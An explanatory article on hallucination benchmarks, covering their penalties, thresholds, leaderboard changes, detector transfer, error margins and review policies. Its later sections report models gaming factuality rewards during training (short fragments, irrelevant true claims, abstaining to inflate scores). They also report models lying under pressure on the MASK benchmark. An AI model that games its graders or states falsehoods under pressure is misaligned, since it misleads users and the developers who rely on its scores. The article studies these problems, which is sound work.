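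| Policy | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer everything | 62 | 38 | 100% | 24 | −280 |
| answer if more than 50% sure | 56 | 14 | 32% | 42 | −70 |
| answer if more than 90% sure | 38 | 2 | 3% | 36 | 20 |
| never answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but a different policy is best under each score. Accuracy is highest when the model answers everything, and the hallucination rate is lowest when it never answers. The 50% policy scores best with a penalty of 1, and the 90% policy scores best with a penalty of 9.

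### Choosing the penalty

The Omniscience Index has a penalty of 1, which sets a confidence threshold of 50%. That is too low for questions like the one about an elevator's capacity. Answering only when more than 90% sure would suit such questions better, but in the example above that policy comes second on the index.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract half a point instead. On the launch figures, this would lift all four models in the earlier table above zero, the score of a silent model. But it would also lower the threshold to one-third, so a model would gain by giving answers that it expected to be wrong nearly two times out of three. That seems a large drawback to accept in order to move the silent model down the ranking.

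Changing the penalty can also change the models' ranking. With a penalty of 3, Haiku would have beaten the other three models in that table, scoring about −50, against −56 for Claude 4.1 Opus, −78 for Grok 4 and −109 for GPT-5 (high). All four would have scored far below a model that answered no questions.

A weakness of this kind of rescoring is that models might answer differently if the prompt stated the penalty. The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that answers when it is at least 51% confident and one that answers only when it is at least 90% confident are both following the instruction reasonably, but the index gives the first an advantage.

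Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold and the penalty stated in each question. They note that some human exams do this, including past versions of the American SAT. If the threshold is hidden, a model that rarely answers when unsure will do best under some penalties, and one that often does will do best under others. Stating the threshold means that one model could in principle do best under all of them, by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold, which they call behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it by asking the same questions with several thresholds and checking how the numbers of right and wrong answers change.

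They also want established benchmarks to adopt stated thresholds, so that developers can't improve their main scores by bluffing. An ideal penalty would match the harm a mistake does in real use, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. A stated threshold is a compromise that still treats all wrong answers as equally bad and sorts every reply into right, wrong or "I don't know".

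Real replies don't always fit those categories, so the grading rules also affect the score. In one example from the AA-Omniscience grading prompt, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it isn't aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the grader has to label the reply "not attempted". A model can therefore guess without risking a point if it first says it doesn't know. That seems fair when the hedge is honest, but a user may still act on the wrong name.

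The boundary between partly correct and incorrect matters too, because only an incorrect answer loses a point or adds to the numerator of the hallucination rate. A reply of "25" is partly correct when the answer is 24.8. But when the answer is version 1.5.0, the prompt counts "1.5" as incorrect, even though it describes that reply as "correct but incomplete". A model that tends to shorten version numbers will therefore have a higher hallucination rate.

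### Results from 2026

The highest index score on the original questions rose quickly, from 4.8 at launch to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in early 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and to 44 in September. The company then released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, and renamed the index the "Net Score". Many of the questions are different, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

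On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each measure of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and came third on Net Score with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

These figures are enough to work out roughly how Carbon and Fable answered the questions:

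| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Fable answered about nine more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon, and about 17 more incorrectly. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With half a point off for each, the models would nearly tie, at 57 for Fable and 56 for Carbon. With one point off, Carbon would lead by eight points. With nine points off, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable −130, though Fable might decline more questions if the prompt stated that penalty.

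Argon's hallucination rate of 4% doesn't make it the best of the three. It wasn't among the top three on Net Score, so its score was at most about 46. Given its hallucination rate, that means it got at most about 49% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to only between 2% and 4% of all the questions, but it also answered at least ten fewer questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon did.

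Artificial Analysis also combines these results with other tests in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis doesn't use the Net Score for this. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points out of 100, of which 10 depend on accuracy and 5 on the hallucination rate:

contribution = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

Under this formula, a model that never answered would get 5 points. Based on its launch figures, GPT-5 (high) would get about 4.9, with 3.9 for accuracy and just under 1 for its hallucination rate. The model that never answered would therefore score slightly higher than one that answered 39% of the questions correctly.

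The formula also has a problem because the hallucination rate can rise when a model learns more. If Fable 5.1 replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a correct answer, its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, which would add 0.10 points to its score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, which would subtract 0.11. On these rounded figures, the model's score would not improve. The Net Score doesn't have this problem, since a correct answer always adds the same amount to it.

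### When a limited answer counts as a hallucination

In some tests the right response is always to abstain. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test in which 57 language models responded to 200 invented species names. Any knowledge of these species that a model claims is false. A model that refused every request would correctly get a perfect score, but the score wouldn't show whether the model could give correct information about real species.

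It is hard to decide how to count claims of limited knowledge. If only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge count as hallucinations, the rate is between 0 and 0.5% for the most advanced models and about 65% for the worst. If claims of limited knowledge count as well, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%. Either count is defensible, because a claim of limited knowledge falsely implies that the species exists but also warns the user not to expect much.

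Helmholtz HZI deals with this by giving partial credit. A refusal earns 3 points, a limited answer 2, an intermediate one 1 and a claim of extensive knowledge 0, and a model's score is its average over all the names. This uses more of the information in the labels than a yes-or-no count, but very different sets of answers can still produce the same average. A model that claimed limited knowledge of every species would score 2, and so would one that refused two-thirds of the names and claimed extensive knowledge of the rest. The second model's hallucination rate would be 33%, while the first's would be 0% or 100%, depending on whether limited answers count as hallucinations.

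## Comparing scores between models and benchmarks

A trust score of 0.8 can mean different things for two models, even when the detector ranks both models' answers equally well. Suppose software shows only answers that score at least 0.8, and for each model these include 70% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones. If model A is right on 80% of the questions and model B on 40%, then 93% of A's displayed answers will be true, compared with 70% of B's.

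Scores can also shift from one model to the next. If every answer from model B scored 0.2 lower, its AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.8 would withhold many true answers that previously passed.

### Detectors and unfamiliar models

The HalluScoring 2026 competition tested hallucination scoring on Arabic questions. Alansari and colleagues limited the 13 teams to open models with at most 13 billion parameters and banned retrieval, then ran each system on answers that the teams hadn't seen. The best AUROC was 0.772 on new questions answered by the five models whose answers were in the training data, and 0.767 on 412 answers from two models that weren't included in it.

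Those two results came from different teams. Eleven systems, including four baselines from the organisers, were scored on both tests. Nine did worse on the unfamiliar models, but scores fell by an average of 0.027 across all eleven, so the detectors mostly kept their ability to rank answers.

Their thresholds didn't always work as well on the unfamiliar models. A system called Sense had an AUROC of 0.720 on those models but a macro-F1 of only 0.48. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones, so unlike AUROC it depends on the threshold. One of the baselines ranked the answers slightly less well than Sense did, with an AUROC of 0.701, but had a macro-F1 of 0.62. Sense's macro-F1 had also been 0.62 on the familiar models, and it probably fell because most of the unfamiliar models' answers were on one side of its threshold.

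Anyone who moves a detector to a new model, or to a new version of the same model, should therefore label some of that model's answers, use those to choose the threshold again, and check it on other answers.

Development scores in the competition could also be misleading. REGLAT, the winner on new questions, had an AUROC of 0.941 on the development set but 0.772 on the test. Alansari and colleagues explain that the development set mixed two datasets, while the test used only HalluScore, which has harder questions. Their counts imply that 800 of the 1,300 development answers came from the other dataset, HalluTruthQA. For the test on unfamiliar models, the development answers must all have come from HalluScore, and the six best systems' scores fell much less, from 0.75–0.83 to 0.72–0.77.

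Some questions may also have leaked between data splits. By the same arithmetic, the training and test sets used 621 and 206 HalluScore questions, which together are all 827 in the dataset. The 100 HalluScore questions in the development set must then have overlapped with one of those sets or come from somewhere else.

### New languages and subjects

*CrossHallu* tests whether a detector trained in one language or on one set of questions works on another. The researchers trained a small classifier for each of six open models, using its hidden states, attention patterns and token probabilities. They used TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of the same questions, and HalluScore. The table shows the classifiers' AUROCs on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions for each set of training data.

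| Model | Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

A detector trained in English worked as well as one trained in Arabic for Phi-4-mini, but was no better than guessing for Silma, an Arabic-optimised model. Training on different Arabic questions did work well for Silma. Successful transfer between languages on one model is therefore weak evidence that a detector will transfer on another.

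Some of the other transfer results depend on very few answers. Training on Arabic TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore raised Phi-4-mini's AUROC on HalluScore from 0.57 to 0.72, which the paper attributes to cleaner training examples. But Phi-4-mini's F1 on HalluScore was 97.77% in all six runs, exactly the score a detector would get by flagging every answer if 197 of the 206 were hallucinated. If so, the AUROC depends on only nine non-hallucinated answers and could easily be off by 0.15.

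The researchers also had to use the whole batch of test answers to rescale the features separately for each language, because the models gave lower probabilities to Arabic tokens than to English ones. A product that scores answers one at a time would first have to collect a batch of answers in the new language, though it wouldn't need labels for this step.

### Vectara's old and new leaderboards

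Comparing published hallucination rates raises similar problems, as a change to Vectara's leaderboard illustrates. The leaderboard uses HHEM to grade whether summaries are faithful to an article. In November 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half of the new articles are complex texts such as technical manuals.

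The old rates below are from the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, and the new ones are from Vectara's announcement of the change, which gives only a lower limit for several models.

| Model | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
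| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | above 10% |

Flash-Lite's rate barely changed, but it rose from 44th on the old list to first among the models that answered at least 95% of the time, partly because Vectara dropped older models. The new test also changed the order of the models, as well as their rates: GPT-5 with high reasoning and gpt-oss-120b had both been ahead of Flash-Lite and were now well behind it.

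Harder articles are only part of the explanation. Vectara also rewrote the prompt, which now prohibits inference and limits the summary to less than 20% of the article's length. A longer article allows a longer summary, and one unsupported claim can make the whole summary count as hallucinated. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an unsupported claim, and a summary with 20 has about an 18% chance. A model's hallucination rate can therefore be higher on long articles even if each claim is no more likely to be unsupported.

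The treatment of refusals changed too. Under the old method, Vectara excluded the 169 documents that at least one model had refused, and calculated every model's rate on the remaining 831. All the models were graded on the same documents, but adding one oversensitive model could change every model's rate. Under the new method, each model's rate covers only the articles that it summarised. A model that would hallucinate on 10% of all the articles, and on 40% of the hardest 5%, would see its rate fall to 8.4% if it refused those hardest ones. Vectara publishes the answer rate so that readers can notice such refusals.

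### How much of a gap is chance

Rates near the top of the old leaderboard were too close to rank. The usual 95% margin for a rate p measured on n answers is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A rate of 0.7% has a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points on 1,000 documents, and about 0.6 on the 831 that Vectara used. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.7%, had six hallucinated summaries, and o3-mini-high, at 0.8%, had seven. Second and fourth place therefore differed by one summary, which HHEM could have misclassified.

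The simple formula is crude when there are only six cases. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, gives Gemini 2.0 Flash a range of 0.3% to 1.6%. Even GPT-5's 1.4%, or 12 summaries, isn't clearly different from Gemini's 0.7%.

The larger set of 7,700 articles makes the margins of error much smaller. A rate of 3.3% has a margin of 0.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 13.6% has a margin of 0.8 points, so chance could not plausibly reverse their order. But these margins account only for the choice of articles. If HHEM systematically misjudges one model's style, testing more articles won't correct the error.

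### HalluHard

Summarizing is easy in one respect, because the model is given the source. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and requires them to cite sources for their factual claims. Each conversation has three turns, with another language model writing a follow-up question after each of the first two answers.

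For the first three subjects, the grader takes five claims from each answer and searches the web for the cited source, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, an answer correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but describes the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the reference answers should not change over time, so the claim counts as hallucinated. For programming, the grader flags a whole response if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

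The benchmark has 950 starting questions, but the main results use 500 of them to save money: 100 from each of the first three subjects and all 200 from programming. These are the hallucination rates for two models with and without web search:

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
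| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The 60% average for Opus combines three percentages of claims with one percentage of whole responses, and a true claim counts as a failure if the model attached the wrong citation to it. The average therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what Opus said was false.

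Search roughly halved the average for Opus. Fan and colleagues emphasise that search fixed bad references more than bad content. The figures for research questions support this, though more strongly for GPT-5.2 than for Opus. The same claim can have both a bad reference and bad content.

| Model | Bad reference, no search | Bad reference, search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, search |
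|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed about three-quarters of GPT-5.2's bad references but less than a third of its unsupported content. For Claude Opus, it removed about four-fifths of the bad references and two-thirds of the unsupported content. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages. The result may therefore partly measure which sources a model tends to cite. A lawyer or doctor might still prefer the model that looks for the original paper.

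The rate went up with search in two cases, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus in programming and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 in law. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. For Opus, each figure comes from 600 responses and has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

The margins for law, research and medicine are harder to work out. Each rate comes from up to 1,500 claims, which would give a margin of about 2.5 points at a rate of 50% if the claims were independent. But 15 claims come from each conversation, and mistakes cluster. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from a first answer appeared again later. When claims cluster, the margin grows by a factor of:

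√(1 + (claims per conversation − 1) × correlation between them)

If the correlation is 0.2, which is only a guess, the factor is about 1.9 and the margin becomes 5 points. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. A 5-point margin would explain this odd result, because medium effort may be no worse than low.

The grader adds its own errors. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten research answers. The grader agreed with the students' consensus on 97% of references and 88% of content judgments, while the students agreed with each other on 94% and 93%. So the grader is less reliable on content, where most of the failures are. Nobody reported a similar check for law or medicine.

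Hallucination rates on HalluHard are much higher than on some older tests. OpenAI reported rates of at most 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing on LongFact and FActScore, which also break long answers into claims. Without search, the same model averaged 64.8% on HalluHard. Search explains part of the gap, but GPT-5.2 with search still had a rate of 38.2% on HalluHard. Fan and colleagues point out that the older tests mostly cover topics well documented on the web. The graders in those tests also typically read short search extracts, which can't show whether a paper supports a detail deep in its text.

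Obscurity seems to matter more than subject. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about little-known artworks and papers, and about invented ones. Models tended to decline to answer about the invented items but to guess about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen a few traces of a real item, which are enough to prompt a guess. A model that does well on invented names, such as the made-up species that Helmholtz HZI uses, could therefore still mislead people about real but rare ones.

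### Do the benchmarks agree?

Rank correlation measures whether two tests put models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Models rank in a fairly stable order within HalluHard. Across the 15 model configurations without search, the rank correlation between law and programming, calculated from the published rates, is 0.86. That is high given that one rate counts claims and the other counts responses, partly because the list includes small and large versions of the same models, which are easy to tell apart.

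Benchmarks from different organisations can agree much less closely. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese and scored them separately for factual and faithful answers, with 100 as the best score. Ten of the highest-ranked models also appear on Vectara's August 2025 list.

| Model | Vectara rate (low is good) | University of Hong Kong faithfulness (high is good) | Factuality, same study (high is good) |
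|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 84 | 49 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 1.4% | 100 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 80 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 80 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 84 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 80 | 49 |
| o4-mini | 4.6% | 96 | 44 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.8% | 96 | 64 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | 80 | 71 |
| o3 | 6.8% | 100 | 49 |

Vectara's rate and the Hong Kong faithfulness score are both supposed to measure faithfulness, but the rank correlation between them is −0.18 (counting a good result as high on both). Vectara tested more than one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, but using the other versions changes this correlation only to 0.06. OpenAI's o3 has a perfect Hong Kong faithfulness score and the worst Vectara rate of the ten models. The correlation between Vectara's rate and the Hong Kong factuality score is 0.09, and the correlation between the two Hong Kong scores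 is −0.03.

These correlations are imprecise. With ten models, a measured correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The list also leaves out models that did badly on both Hong Kong tests, and including them would probably raise the agreement between those two scores. Still, a strong positive correlation between the two faithfulness tests looks unlikely for these models.

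Much of the disagreement may be noise. All the faithfulness scores are multiples of 4, as they would be if the test had 25 questions. A score of 80 would then have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it couldn't be reliably distinguished from 96. On Vectara's list, rates of 1.3% and 2.0% are also too close to tell apart.

Other disagreements are too large to be noise. GPT-5 and Grok 4 have both taken at least four of the tests covered so far:

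| Test | What the number counts | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, August 2025 | summaries flagged by HHEM | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| University of Hong Kong, faithfulness | score out of 100, high is good | 100 | 80 |
| University of Hong Kong, factuality | score out of 100, high is good | 72 | 71 |
| HalluScore | confident falsehoods, out of all questions | 25% | 65% |
| AA-Omniscience at launch | wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 81% | 64% |

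GPT-5 looks better on every test except AA-Omniscience. Both models got 39% of those questions right, but GPT-5 guessed more often on the rest, so the denominator doesn't explain the exception. Many HalluScore questions have a false premise, and a model avoids a hallucination by pointing this out. GPT-5 may be good at noticing false premises but often fail to recognize that it doesn't know the answer to a valid question. The labelling rules also differ, since HalluScore doesn't count hedged mistakes as hallucinations.

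The relationship between general ability and hallucination can reverse depending on the task. On HalluHard, larger and newer models from the same company usually have lower rates. On Vectara's new leaderboard, several of the strongest models of late 2025 had rates above 10%, while the small Flash-Lite had the lowest. A summary should contain only what is in the article, and a capable model may add reasonable inferences that are not there. Answering legal questions from memory requires a lot of knowledge. Vectara's test is therefore more useful for choosing a model to summarise contracts, and HalluHard for choosing one for legal research.

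Tools and settings need to match as well. Giving Opus web search changed its HalluHard average by 30 points, more than the gap between the best and worst Claude models without search. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning turned off and 25.7% with reasoning effort set to high. Fan and colleagues couldn't include Gemini with search because their grader couldn't open the links Gemini returned, so the results don't show which company's search-assisted model is best.

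Who owns the grader also matters. Vectara's detector graded the August 2025 list, on which Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises a similar concern about a factuality benchmark that Google created and Google's model topped. It credits Google with using outside data, keeping some questions private and documenting the method, but says that independent replication would give more confidence. This doesn't show that either company favoured its own model, but a company can unintentionally tune a model to its own grader by using that grader during development.

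### When the benchmark changes

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, where an estimated 3% of the reference answers are wrong. That leaves little room to distinguish between strong models. Benchmark developers then often remove the questions that every leading model gets right, which lowers scores even though the models haven't changed.

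Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong and declines 12. The developers then remove 40 questions that all the models answered correctly.

| Measure | Original 100 questions | Remaining 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Right minus wrong, as in the Omniscience Index | 52 | 20 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 18% | 30% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 60% |

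The last measure, the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, doesn't change because its denominator never included the removed questions. If every model had answered the removed questions correctly, the models keep the same order on all four measures, but the gaps between them grow on the first three. For example, a 10-point lead in accuracy becomes a lead of about 17 points.

Running the same model with the same settings on both versions of a benchmark can show whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had an accuracy of 67% on the original AA-Omniscience questions and 68% on version 1.1, which suggests that the new set is about as hard for that model, as measured by accuracy. One model isn't enough to convert old scores into new ones, because the new mix of subjects might raise or lower another model's score more.

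Even a correctly designed leaderboard can display a wrong number. An older copy of the Artificial Analysis page lists Claude 4.1 Opus as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 0%, but its rate in the launch results was 48%. The zero was probably a missing value.

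## Deciding what to trust by a score

Once someone sets a threshold for the score, software can show the answers on one side of it and hold back the rest for checking. The number of false answers shown depends partly on the score and partly on how many answers were false to begin with.

Suppose a score flags 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones. In a batch of 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, it flags 80 of the false answers and 90 of the true ones. Of the 170 flagged answers, 47% are false. It passes the other 830, of which 20 (2.4%) are false. If 400 of the 1,000 answers were false, the same score and threshold would pass 620 answers, of which 80 (12.9%) would be false.

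| False to begin with | Answers flagged | False, of those flagged | Answers passed | False, of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 893 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 830 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 380 | 84% | 620 | 12.9% |

If f is the share of all answers that are false, d the share of false answers that the score flags, and a the share of true answers that it flags, then:

false share of passed answers = f × (1 − d) / [f × (1 − d) + (1 − f) × (1 − a)]

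A vendor can measure d and a on its own test set and report them accurately, but f depends on the customer's model and questions. The customer can estimate f by labelling a random sample of answers before applying the score. The customer can also use this sample to check d and a, which may change when the questions get harder.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much a missed falsehood costs compared with a needless check. Suppose each check costs $2 of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer always spots a false answer. The threshold above is one of three a team could set on this score. A lenient threshold flags 50% of false answers and 2% of true ones, while a strict one flags 95% of false answers and 40% of true ones. The table shows the total cost for 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, when each missed falsehood costs $10, $50 or $500.

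| Policy | Answers checked (needlessly) | False answers missed | Cost at $10 | Cost at $50 | Cost at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check nothing | 0 (0) | 100 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| lenient | 68 (18) | 50 | $636 | $2,636 | $25,136 |
| middle | 170 (90) | 20 | $540 | $1,340 | $10,340 |
| strict | 455 (360) | 5 | $960 | $1,160 | $3,410 |
| check everything | 1,000 (900) | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

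If trusting a false answer costs $10, the middle threshold is the cheapest policy. At $50 the strict threshold is cheapest, and at $500 it is cheapest for the reviewer to read every answer. The cheapest policy also depends on the share of false answers. If 400 of the answers were false, checking every answer would be cheaper than the strict threshold even at $50, costing $2,000 instead of $2,240.

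A calibrated score makes the choice simpler. If an answer has a probability p of being false and a missed falsehood costs M, showing the answer costs p × M on average. Checking it costs C, so the check is worthwhile when:

p > C / M

If a check costs $2, the threshold is a 20% chance of being false when a miss costs $10, 4% when it costs $50, and 0.4% when it costs $500. On a trust score, these thresholds are 0.80, 0.96 and 0.996. Few scores are likely to be accurate enough near 1 to support the last two. In Cherif's tests, for example, 36% of the answers in the group with an average confidence of 0.93 were hallucinations. If a score is poorly calibrated, it is safer to build a table like the one above from labelled answers.

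Reviewers also miss some of the false answers they read. If they catch only 70% of them, a check prevents less damage, and the 4% cutoff rises to 5.7%.

### When a score becomes a target

Developers also train models to score well, and a model can often raise its score without becoming more truthful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem from work at Meta. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. They took the reward from VeriScore, a program that splits a long answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each.

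Rewarding a model only for precision, the share of claims with supporting evidence, made its answers shorter and less detailed. An answer with a single supported claim has a precision of 100%, while one with 45 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 90%. If the reward also counts the number of supported claims, the model can still score well with claims that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

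The final reward had three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. On six sets of questions, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, the number of supported claims rose by 23%, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time. Chen and colleagues trained with a faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original, but the two check claims in much the same way, so a model that had learned to exploit one would probably score well on the other.

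In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five. They also applied all five methods to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With two exceptions on long answers, no method did significantly better than the original model on any of four test sets.

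These are some of the changes they measured when they followed each method's own test procedure:

| Method | What rose | What fell or went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | factuality of biographies | a judge preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 38% of the time (published figure: 51%) |
| FactAlign | combined precision and detail of the released model, by 2.7 points | the same measure fell by 2.6 points when they retrained a model without the general-purpose data |
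| KnowRL | score on SimpleQA, from 2.0 to 5.7 | the released model declined most of the questions |
| FactGRPO | precision on biographies, from 35.8% to 36.9% | supported claims per biography, from 12.1 to 10.9 |
| FAITH | precision on short questions, by 0.3 points on average | it never declined a question, although its reward favours appropriate refusals |

The FactGRPO run used only a tenth of the published amount of training, so it is weak evidence about the full method.

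KnowRL shows how a model can gain by abstaining. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with a probability q of being right averages 3q − 1 points by answering, so it does better to decline unless q is above 2/3. That is a reasonable policy, but the reported score leaves refusals out of the denominator. If a model got 20 of 1,000 questions right and then declined 650 it used to get wrong, its score would rise from 2.0% to 5.7% with no new correct answers.

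FAITH shows how a model can earn reward with a shorter answer. Its reward accepts any answer that appears inside the reference answer, so a fragment can pass. Its training examples were also short, and the trained model replied with one word when Amatya and colleagues gave it prompts that called for long answers.

In 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, some claims had supporting evidence but were irrelevant to the prompt. VeriScore counts such claims as successes. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. Switching the judge model or the source of evidence also changed the results more than any training method did, so a gain of a few points means little unless both models were graded with the same judge and evidence source.

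Developers can add a term to the reward for each shortcut they notice. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, includes a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. These terms can't cover shortcuts that nobody has noticed, so developers should keep at least one grader out of training and report answer length, abstentions and the number of correct, relevant claims before and after training.

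### Honesty under pressure

A model that answers neutral questions accurately may still write something false when a prompt pushes it to. The MASK benchmark from Ren and colleagues tests for this by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions about the same facts.

Each of Ren and colleagues' 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. They ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

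*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses MASK, lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts make a well-known fact inconvenient, or give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The most capable models were accurate on more than 70% of the neutral questions. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

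Like hallucination scores, MASK's honesty score rewards evasion. It is 100% minus the percentage of lies, and an evasive reply doesn't count as a lie, so a model that always evaded would score 100%. Ren and colleagues also report the share of plainly honest replies, which doesn't reward evasion.

To check the automatic labels, the researchers labeled 150 examples themselves, and the two sets agreed 86% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of the role the prompt had given it and asked whether it had lied. Excluding evasive replies, its answers matched the labels 84% of the time. With error rates like these, a one-point gap between two models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 Preview, is not meaningful.

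An instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by about 12 points for Llama-2-7B and 9 for Llama-2-13B. The instruction gave the models no new facts, so the prompt alone can change how far their statements depart from their answers to neutral questions. A company that uses a model to write press releases should therefore test it on press releases, because a good score on trivia doesn't show that it will report an unflattering figure correctly.

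### How people respond to a displayed score

Many products show users a score or a warning beside the answer and let them decide whether to trust it. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems. They overlook signs of error, or think the system's judgment is better than their own.

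*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which people relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

Warnings have had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier lab studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and highlighting helped users catch errors. In another study, marking uncertain words made people rely less on wrong answers, but it often slowed them down and didn't reliably help them rely on the right ones.

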